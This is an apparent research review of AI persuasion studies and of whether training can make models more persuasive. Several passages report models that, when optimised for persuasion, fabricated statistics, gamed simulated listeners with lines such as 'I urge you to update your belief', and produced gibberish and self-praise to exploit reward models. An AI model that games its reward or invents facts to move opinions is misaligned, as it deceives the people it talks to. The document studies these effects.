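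One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. The AI mostly changed the opinions of those who didn't already support the petition, but its effect on signing was concentrated among those who did. People who already want to protect trees have little need for more facts about forests, but they may need a reason to sign today. Claim density could therefore predict how well a message changes opinions but be a poor guide to whether it gets people to act.

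The fourth experiment against experts tested whether AI is better than people at prompting action, which the petition experiments couldn't do because they had no human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about a neutral topic, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

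Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the neutral conversation, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and donors who talked to it gave about 13 pence more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

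This is the strongest evidence that AI's advantage extends beyond answers on a rating scale, but the reason for that advantage is less clear. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy they had already tested in the petition experiments. They didn't include a slowed AI, so the result doesn't show whether volume was decisive here too, though the petition results give some reason to doubt it.

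The sums at stake were also tiny. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser cost £23 and brought in less than 7 pence extra. Canvassers normally ask for much more than a pound, and a technique that persuades someone to give 20 pence of unexpected money may not persuade them to set up a monthly payment.

### What remains after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants to a follow-up survey. On the policy issues, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. In these conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

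AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. Its effects didn't fade faster than people's. They might have if long, rapid messages had worked by overwhelming listeners before they could think of objections. An effect that lasts for months is also hard to dismiss as participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. But the researchers hadn't preregistered this survey, and the lower end of the interval for AI's effect is close to zero.

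Earlier conversations with the AI or a canvasser had no detectable effect on how much participants donated when the researchers gave them another £1 about four and a half months later.

The headline scores don't show that persuasion fades. Most of the opinions that AI changed later drifted back, while a program that an autonomous agent repaired keeps working unless someone changes it. The immediate effect matters most when people act straight away, for example by donating, signing or voting the same day. For lasting influence, a persuader would probably have to keep returning.

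Returning for repeated conversations might renew the effect or add to it, but Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research. One reason for caution is that Liu and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive as their quiz went on, while human persuaders did not. But Claude had instructions to mislead people on about half the questions, so they had good reason to stop trusting it. A chatbot that was usually right might keep its influence for longer.

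### Text, paid listeners and strangers

All the comparisons with skilled people took place in text. This matters most for canvassers, who usually rely on their voice and face, though it is uncertain how much they lost by working in text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video political messages were only slightly more persuasive than text, and another study in which attentive, non-judgmental listening added nothing to persuasion by video. Neither study compared a live AI with an expert who was speaking.

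The participants were volunteers from an online panel, paid about £12 an hour. AI's advantage held in people's first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual participants. But everyone had agreed to spend time on a political conversation. A campaign has to get people's attention first, and for mass persuasion, the number of people it reaches may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

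Participants also didn't know for certain whether they were talking to a machine, and the evidence is mixed on whether knowing makes people harder to persuade. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people who know or suspect that AI is involved become more critical of its arguments. In the GPT-4 debates, however, participants who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side, although Salvi and colleagues point out that a good argument might have made them suspect an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

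Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might be more persuasive than debaters and canvassers, and so might anyone the listener already trusts. A doctor who texts a patient about a vaccine starts with trust that no debater had in these experiments. A 14-minute chat with a stranger also lacks that trust, so it can't test Barnes's forecasts about AI companions and trusted assistants.

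## Does training on checkable tasks also change how persuasive a model is?

Training on checkable tasks seems to improve a model's ordinary answers somewhat, but there is little evidence that it makes the model better at changing minds. The experiment that best isolates this training used other models as judges. In experiments with human listeners, newer models were about as persuasive as older ones or slightly more so, but they also differed in much more than this training.

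Training on checkable tasks could make a model less persuasive, make it more persuasive, or have little effect. In RLVR, a program checks each attempt, and training makes whatever passes more likely. A test of payment code doesn't reward tact, so after enough of this training a model could become blunt or lose its ability to play a role. It could also become more persuasive as a side effect, because practice on long problems may help it choose a good argument or recall more facts. Or the training might change how a model writes code and leave its conversation mostly unchanged. Developers also train on human preferences, so testing a released model reveals only the combined effect.

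### Mathematics training and chat answers

RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both the prompts and the reward, so comparing them doesn't show which one made the difference. Yin and colleagues separated the effects of prompts and reward when they trained their 4-billion-parameter model, keeping the algorithm and the number of prompts the same. They measured chat performance with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each answer with a reference model's answer to the same request. The score is the share of comparisons the trained model wins, adjusted for answer length.

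| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | Answer checker | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics with an answer checker raised the chat score by 25.6 points, although the training included no chat. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it by 56.9 points. Mathematics training improved chat 45% as much as chat training did, while the two models finished with almost the same mathematics score. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its chat score rose from 14.2% to 35.6% after mathematics training and to 63.6% after chat training.

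Training on more checkable questions didn't raise the chat score further. General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many questions, won 30.3% of its comparisons. This makes sense, because an answer checker gives the same reward to a clear explanation and a confusing one if both end in the right number.

Part of the rise from 4.3% may also have little to do with better conversation, because almost any reinforcement learning might teach a pretrained model to give a complete answer and stop. When Yin and colleagues trained the model to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, its chat score fell to 2.6%, which counts against this explanation because practice with the format wasn't enough. But that training also cut its mathematics score to 46.2%, which suggests that it damaged the model more generally.

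The results are less encouraging for a model that already converses well. Yin and colleagues took the version that scored 61.2% on AlpacaEval, a chat test, and trained it on checked mathematics. Its AlpacaEval score fell to 52.2%, while its score on Arena-Hard, another chat test, barely changed, from 79.4% to 80.2%. When they trained it on questions from many subjects instead, both scores fell by less than a point. Starting from a model that converses well is closer to what a company does when it adds RLVR to a working chatbot, and in these tests the effect on conversation ranged from roughly nothing to a moderate loss.

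The scores also depend on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the mathematics model scored 8.9% and the chat model 21.9%. The chat model still scored higher, but by 13 points instead of 31.

Neither judge measured persuasion. In AlpacaEval, the judge picks the better of two answers, whereas a persuasion experiment measures people's opinions before and after a conversation. A balanced summary of the arguments about the monarchy could win on AlpacaEval without changing any reader's opinion. Each test conversation was also just one question and one answer, so the model never had to respond to an objection. Yin and colleagues ran their models without extended thinking and did no agentic training, the kind most relevant to long autonomous work.

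### Staying in character

Persuaders sometimes play a part, such as a friendly fundraiser or a worried neighbour, and RLVR may weaken that ability. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, explain why with a simplified model of what the training does to a style of writing. If a model uses style s for some share of its attempts, its new share after training is proportional to

old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)·μ],

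where μ is the chance of solving the problem in that style and β is the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose a model explains half of its answers plainly and gives the other half in the voice of a chatty salesman. It solves 60% of problems in the plain style and 20% in the chatty one. With β = 0.5, the factors are 4.8 and 2.3, so the plain style's share grows from 50% to 68%. The checker never looked at the style, but the chatty answers became rarer because they were more often wrong.

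To test this, Oh and colleagues trained copies of one model on school mathematics with matched training budgets. Standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised the model's average score on MATH500 from 42.5% to 46.8%. Its score for staying in character on PersonaGym, a role-playing test, fell by only 4%, from 3.19 to 3.06. Training the model to imitate correct answers instead lowered the PersonaGym score to 2.53.

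The loss was also easy to avoid. When Oh and colleagues put a randomly chosen character description before each mathematics problem, the role-playing score rose to 3.41 and the mathematics score was still 47.1%. A developer could therefore keep a model's role-playing ability without giving up checkable rewards.

The experiment measured whether the model stayed in character, not whether it changed anyone's opinion. A small loss in that ability would probably matter little in the contests with debaters and canvassers, where the models had instructions to persuade with information. It might matter more for a companion chatbot, whose influence depends on keeping one personality for months.

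### Reasoning models with human listeners

A direct test would have people talk to the same model before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI did something fairly close in its safety checks, asking people to rate replies to posts on ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. In early 2025 it reported that replies by GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each had roughly an 80–90% chance of being rated above a human reply.

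If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, this was nearly a before-and-after comparison, and it showed no large change. That ten-point range could still hide a modest one. The raters also judged single replies to other people's posts, and a reply that looks convincing to a bystander may not change the mind of the person who wrote the post.

Other studies test this less directly. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compares o3 with human persuaders at getting people to choose a particular policy, but it doesn't include a version of the model without reasoning training. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) compares models with their reasoning switched on and off, but the listeners were also models, and some of the arguments were about answers to exam questions. Switching reasoning off also doesn't undo the training, because the model keeps the weights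 that reinforcement learning produced.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) has the best human data on successive models. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, chatbots argued about raising the US minimum wage or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The main outcome was how many more people took the chatbot's side than in a placebo group. Unlike the persuasive effect on a 0 to 100 scale, this measure excludes shifts from strong to mild opposition.

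The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because in August 2025 the chatbots argued for one fixed side whatever the participant thought, while in November they always argued against the participant's view. Both experiments included Grok 4, so this table uses it as a baseline. It shows how many percentage points each model was ahead of Grok 4, calculated from the published effects.

| Developer | Older model (August) | Minimum wage | College fees | Newer model (November) | Minimum wage | College fees |
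|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | GPT-5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | 2.1 | Gemini 3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

OpenAI's models are the most relevant here because GPT-4.1 answers directly, while GPT-5 can reason at length first. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 was one point behind Grok 4, and GPT-5 was nearly four points ahead of it. The 4.8-point change has a standard error of roughly 2.5, so chance could explain much of it.

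All six comparisons suggest that the newer models are more persuasive, but they are not independent, because they are all measured against the same Grok 4 conversations. An unusually weak result for Grok 4 in November would have made every newer model look better. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of Google's smaller, cheaper models, so its comparison with Gemini 3 partly reflects size. A gain of a few points within a generation is plausible, and RLVR is one of several changes that could have caused it.

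### Released models on both measures

The contests against debaters and canvassers, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first published as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, allow a longer comparison. The researchers used six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call Opus 4.6 the "consistently best-performing model", but it could only have taken part in the later experiments, because the first conversations took place in October 2025, four months before Anthropic released it.

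Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, ranks both Claude models as the most persuasive, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Chen and colleagues also found Claude models the most persuasive overall, using different models and participants.

METR has also measured time horizons for some of the models in these studies. It measured Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on its original tasks, so their horizons can be compared.

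| Model | 50% time horizon | Result in persuasion tests | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 min | About level with members of the public | Salvi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 5–6 min | Behind Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 h 2 min | 18.7 points more support than placebo | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 15.6 points more support than placebo | Chen and colleagues |
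| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | Best of six models | Hackenburg and colleagues |

The two abilities appear to rise together, since the model with the longest horizon was also the most persuasive in its test, but the rankings within the tests follow this pattern less closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had almost the same horizon, and the one with the slightly shorter horizon had the larger persuasive effect, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Opus 4.1 ranked above GPT-5.4 in persuasion, although OpenAI released GPT-5.4 months later.

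The average effect of AI in the contests didn't grow over time either. It was 13.9 points in the first two experiments and 12.8 in the third, which included canvassers. Judging by the timing of the follow-up survey, most conversations in the first two were around November 2025 and those in the third around April 2026. Between those dates, the longest time horizon among the models with published figures more than doubled. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the experiments, so the drop is probably noise.

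This suggests that recent gains in autonomous work have done little to make models more persuasive in short, typed conversations. The evidence is limited because the experiments didn't all use the same models, and the average could hide an improvement in one company's models. All the models also had the same instruction to provide information. If doing so already persuades people about as much as a 14-minute conversation can, a more capable model could have done only slightly better.

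Even exact scores for all six models couldn't isolate the effect of training on checkable tasks. The models also differ in their pretraining text, their size, the human preferences that shaped them and how much they tend to write, and any of these could explain a lead for Claude. Two of the six come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, so the comparison covers only four developers. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 between time horizon and persuasive effect would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

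Models also differ in how willing they are to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. Comparing models on such topics would measure refusals more than skill. Refusals don't explain Claude's lead on ordinary politics, because in the November experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude refused in one conversation and the other models in none.

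Comparing Cursor's Composer 1 and 1.5 would be a much better test, because they share a pretrained model and differ mainly in their later training. If both talked to the same pool of listeners under the same instructions, a difference in persuasive effect would be hard to attribute to anything but that training.

### Does the training work through facts?

The most specific argument that RLVR increases persuasion is that it leads models to make more factual claims in each reply, and that more claims change more minds. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which followed the effect all the way from training to a listener's opinion.

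Even if both steps are right, the effect is probably small. In the contests with debaters, persuasion rose by roughly 2.6 points with each doubling of the number of claims. If training led a model to make 30 claims in a conversation instead of 20, that would be 0.58 of a doubling, or about 1.5 points.

There is only weak evidence that training on checkable tasks (RLVR) leads models to make more factual claims. Longer answers leave more room for facts, but in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, chat answers got longer when a reward model scored them and the prompts became more open-ended. This suggests that preference training is the main source of long replies. RLVR could still add claims by encouraging models to guess, a tendency that Tu and colleagues observed in DeepSeek's R1. A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer will make more claims about any policy, and some of them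 will be false.

False claims wouldn't necessarily weaken a model's case, because listeners in the contests mostly couldn't tell them from true ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. It cautions that this doesn't mean false claims persuade better than true ones, and suggests that a model trying to pack in information may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. If so, a model that knows more could supply more information before its accuracy fell. But RLVR seems better at bringing out what a model already knows than at teaching it new facts, and a persuader would need new facts about subjects like pensions or immigration.

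There is also evidence against the idea that making more claims makes a model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues told half of their chatbots simply to persuade, and told the other half to use the information strategy that had worked best in earlier research by Hackenburg and colleagues. The table shows how many percentage points each combination added to support in November.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information strategy |
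|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 had the largest effect with the plain instruction and the smallest with the information strategy. GPT-4.1 had a smaller drop in the August experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7 points, so the problem predates GPT-5's reasoning training and probably has another cause. The result affects the ranking of the six models in the contests with experts, because those contests all used the information strategy for political issues. With a different instruction, OpenAI's models might have come closer to Claude or even overtaken it.

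Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten persuasion styles. Greater use of sources, evidence and numbers had no detectable link with attitude change. Each extra point for suggesting concrete actions was associated with a 0.38-point shift in the intended direction on a five-point attitude scale, and each extra point for directly rebutting the listener with a 0.33-point shift in the opposite direction.

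Those links may arise partly because the chatbot reacts to the listener. A chatbot has more reason to suggest writing to a politician when the listener is already starting to agree, and more reason to rebut someone who keeps disagreeing. The rating for evidence also measures how prominent evidence was in a conversation, not the number of claims. The contests are better evidence that volume matters, because the researchers deliberately slowed the AI.

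Agentic training might improve persuasion more over several conversations than in a single chat. A model that can work alone for hours could research a voter's concerns, check its facts, and return a week later with an answer to an objection it couldn't answer the first time. The persuaders in these experiments had only one short conversation for each argument, so the results are little evidence about that kind of campaign.

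## Can persuasion be trained as directly as coding?

Developers can train a model to persuade with the same algorithms they use for coding, as several experiments have shown. But they lack a check as cheap and accurate as a software test. Real listeners give a noisy signal that costs a few dollars each time, while simulated listeners respond quickly but often differently from people. Advertising is the main exception, because platforms already record what millions of people click. Despite the worse training signal, a developer who wanted a more persuasive model could probably train one.

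### Tests and listeners compared

A program can test a repair to the online shop in seconds, but scoring a persuader takes about ten minutes of a listener's time. At Barnes's rate of $20 an hour, each conversation costs about $3.33. Paying listeners for a training run with 100 steps of 512 conversations each would cost about $170,000, which a leading developer could easily afford.

Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose the measured shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points because of chance differences between listeners, and one attempt is truly 2 points more persuasive than another. The better attempt would score higher only about 53% of the time, whereas tests nearly always score a working shop above a broken one. Random errors average out over enough conversations, so noise makes training slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

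Trainers also can't reset a person between attempts. A program can make eight identical copies of a broken shop so that GRPO can compare eight attempts to fix it, but someone who has heard one argument for a new tax can't judge seven others without being influenced by the first. The trainer therefore needs eight people, some of whom will be easier to persuade than others.

In other respects, persuasion is easier to score. A model learns nothing from eight failed code repairs because they all get the same score, but it can learn from eight weak conversations because they shift opinions by different amounts. Training also doesn't need a control group, because subtracting the average shift across the conversations removes any change in opinion that would have happened anyway.

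| Signal | Cost of one score | Delay | Main source of error | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Computing time | Seconds | Faults that the tests miss | Pass without doing the work |
| Paid listener | About $3 | About 10 minutes | Differences between people | Make up facts |
| Simulated listener | Computing time | Seconds to minutes | Differences between models and people | Exploit the simulator's quirks |
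| Advertising clicks | Almost nothing for the platform | Until enough people see the text | Chance, since few viewers click | Attract clicks from people who won't buy |

### Learning from real conversations

A trainer can collect conversations once and fit a reward model to them instead of paying for a listener at every step. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this as part of three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of the conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a listener's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model then wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

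The table compares this with the other changes they tested.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much pretraining compute | 1.6 points |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 points |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 points (not significant) |
| Reward model picks the replies, open models | 2.3 points |
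| Reward model picks the replies, leading commercial models | 0.6 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |

The gain from compute is an average over all the models, and size had no reliable effect among those that companies had trained further with their own methods. Picking replies raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore have matched a recently leading model at persuasion.

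A simple formula helps to explain why the commercial models gained less. If a model's possible replies vary in persuasiveness with standard deviation s, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation r with their true persuasiveness, picking the best of k replies gains on average

r · s · c_k,

where c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20, so going from 12 to 20 adds only about 15%. A model that writes 12 nearly identical replies has a small s, and even a perfect reward model would gain little from choosing among them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models do write more consistent replies.

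This method selects among replies without changing the persuader's weights. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model could make good replies more common and improve on them, so 0.6 points isn't an upper limit for commercial models. It could also teach a model to write replies that the reward model overrates, which is less of a risk when selecting from 12 ordinary replies.

The methods that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. Picking replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. The newer GPT-4o's share was 12.5 points lower than the older version's. Telling the newer version to give information lowered its share from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, against 9.4 on average, and about 30% of its claims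 were inaccurate, against 16%.

Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product, because telling another Llama model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Even so, a reward based only on opinion change gives a false claim the same credit as an equally persuasive true one.

Such a reward also favours immediate effects. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept 36% to 42% of the original shift. If a trainer rewarded the shift that remained after a month and waited for new results at each of 100 steps, the run would take more than eight years. Collecting follow-up ratings once and fitting a reward model to them would be much faster, but the ratings would describe conversations with an older model.

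A smaller experiment found that imitation helped and preference training didn't. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at three stages of training, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. The researchers first trained the Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used a preference method that makes the model more likely to produce the more effective of two arguments and less likely to produce the other.

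Training on persuasive arguments raised the average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178, an increase of 0.30 standard deviations. The preference stage raised it only to 0.185, a further 0.03 standard deviations. But with about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for that second effect runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so a benefit nearly as large as that of the previous stage might not have been detected.

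Both training stages also used the same dataset, so the preference stage gave the model little new to learn. And because the researchers didn't test the original Llama model, part of the 0.30 could be recovery from the effects of training on conspiracy websites. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't preregister the study and that their result doesn't show that the two final models are equally persuasive.

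The contrast between the two studies is weak evidence against training on preferences, because neither study let a persuader try new arguments, receive a score for each and adjust, which is how RLVR improves coding.

### Training against a simulated listener

A simulated listener is a second language model that plays the person being persuaded, and a trainer can reset it for every attempt. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used one to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They based the set-up on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender influences a rational receiver by choosing what information to reveal. The listener, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that didn't change during training, chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward was

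score of the final position − score expected from the starting belief.

If the listener starts at 3 and ends at 5, for example, the reward is 2. The persuader was trained with PPO and GRPO, algorithms already used for mathematics and code. This table shows the average shift on the seven-point scale after three rounds of conversation.

| Simulated listener | Before training | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
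| Llama 3.1 8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The persuader improved even against listeners it hadn't trained with, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. The same untrained persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as Llama. People presumably differ from all three models in other ways that the experiment can't show. Its 45 human participants read transcripts and judged whether the simulated listener's reactions were reasonable, but nobody measured whether the trained model could change a person's mind.

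Simulation can also make it easier to tell which step of a long attempt helped. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) take three measurements after every turn from the probabilities the listener model assigns to possible words. The trainer can then reward the particular message that moved the listener. No test can show whether an agent's fourth edit to a payment page helped if the page works only after the tenth.

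But a model can quickly learn to game a simulated listener. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model received a reward only for changing the listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86. In one test setting, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after only 100 training steps. The model also started using lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which might work on a program instructed to report a belief but would probably sound odd to a person.

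The fabricated claims are more worrying than that line, because people mostly failed to spot false claims in the contests with expert debaters. A model that learns to invent statistics may therefore become more persuasive, whereas learning to cheat on tests doesn't make it better at coding.

### Would the gains hold with people?

It is doubtful that simulated listeners would let persuasion be trained as directly as coding, because they often respond to the wrong things. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models' judgments with those of people in online discussions who had confirmed which replies changed their views. The judgments agreed only slightly, with Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the replies had changed a view and the models had also classified half as doing so, those values would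 mean agreement on 54–59% of replies.

The models erred systematically, giving too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. They also favoured superficial formatting, while people responded more to new content and assertive language. Training would amplify such differences because it reinforces whatever raises the score. A model trained with these models as listeners might learn to add headings and mention professors instead of telling a moving story, which works better on people.

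Other studies found problems with simulated people's starting views and responses. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that models matched human changes of opinion only when researchers gave them the participants' real starting views. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns as a simulated customer were short, compared with 15.3% of real customers' turns. Simulated customers were also too polite and informative. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that one GPT simulator's resistance depended far less than real users' on whether an assistant challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users, so better simulators may narrow the gap.

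One result is encouraging for simulation. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write product descriptions, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated customers, voters or users chose between them. The model then trained on the winning version. In one method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. With that method, simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's about 55.9% of the time. Real people then preferred them in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%).

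The near-exact match is probably partly luck, but it shows that a gain against simulated customers can carry over to people. However, these people only chose which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy. A simulated customer might predict that choice well but still predict poorly whether a voter will change sides after a conversation.

Training made the models less honest in this experiment too, although they had instructions to stay truthful. In the case that people checked, the share of product descriptions with misrepresentations rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The largest relative rise was in false information in the non-Llama model's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%. But false information in the Llama model's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

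### Judges for writing

Some researchers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to writing that no program can score, usually by having a language model judge it. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) first used RLVR to train the judge on pairs of texts. People had already marked the better text in each pair, so a program could check the judge's verdicts. To train the writing model, the researchers picked a random text from each group it produced to serve as a reference. The other texts in the group earned +1 if the judge rated them above the reference and −1 if it didn't.

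They compared this judge with an ordinary reward model, which gives each text a single score. The reward model agreed with human preferences on creative writing more often, 64.7% of the time against 57.5%, but it was much easier to game. The writing model trained with it began to produce gibberish in some answers and wrote about seven times as much text explaining how well it had met the request. That model still scored 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, higher than the 8.29 for the model trained with comparisons.

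This suggests that, for training, a judge's resistance to gaming can matter more than its accuracy on ordinary texts. The evidence from human ratings is modest. When Jia and colleagues used comparisons to train a model that could already write well, people rated the trained model better than the original in 47 of 166 cases and worse in 13. They rated it better than a version trained with the ordinary reward model in 28 cases and worse in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

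Other projects give the judge a rubric, a list of qualities to look for. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found that a writing model soon learns to exploit a fixed rubric, so its reward keeps rising while its stories stop improving after a few hundred training steps. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones split the rest equally. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

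The judge was a frozen copy of the original model, so the training needed no human ratings or stronger model. It worked because a model can often recognise a better story than it usually writes. A developer could write a similar rubric for arguments, with criteria such as using specific evidence or answering the main objection.

Such training would probably produce better-written arguments, but it's less clear that they would change more minds. A judge can assess most of a story's qualities from the text alone, but an argument's effect also depends on what the listener already believes, and models are poor at predicting that effect. People may also judge the quality of writing separately from its persuasiveness, as the raters did in Llama's formal debates.

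### Clicks and purchases

Advertising has a training signal based on what people do. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Advertisers had often run the same picture with several texts, so Meta could pair texts that got more clicks with texts that got fewer. It trained a reward model on these pairs, then used PPO to train AdLlama to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

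In a ten-week experiment, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected advertisements. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The published standard error implies that the true relative gain could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.7% to 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their texts. Meta's system shows the versions that perform best, so the extra versions could have raised clicks even if the average text was no better. In either case, the evidence comes from ordinary Facebook users who weren't taking part in a paid study of persuasion.

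Meta would have preferred to train on purchases, but they were too rare and noisy. An advertiser needs about 62,000 views of each text for the difference between click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% to be twice its standard error. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, detecting the same relative difference in purchases would take about 3.2 million views of each.

Jiang and colleagues place their method somewhere between RLHF and RLVR. Clicks are objective and a computer can count them, but a reward model still has to predict them for each new text. AdLlama also trained only once, on past results, so it couldn't try a new style and learn from the response. Repeatedly retraining the model on clicks from its newest ads would be closer to how models learn to code.

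Getting someone to click also takes very little persuasion. Someone may click on a bookshop's advertisement out of curiosity and buy nothing, and a headline that gets clicks may do little to change a political opinion. Meta's result shows that developers can train directly on some human behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the same method would produce a model that can win a long argument.

### Do developers have a reason to train for it?

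Advertising companies have a clear incentive to train models to persuade. Jiang and colleagues cite a forecast of $513 billion in worldwide online advertising spending in 2025, and they suggest using the same method for marketing emails, customer support and public health messages. El and Zou argue that competition will push companies and campaigns toward such training, because the public suffers most of the harm from deceptive messages, while the senders may pay only if a court finds them liable.

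A company that mainly sells a general assistant has less reason to train a model to persuade, unless it also earns money from advertising or sales. Its customers pay for working code and have less use for a model that changes their opinions. Training a model to code also helps the company's own researchers. Coding therefore attracts more investment for commercial reasons as well as technical ones.

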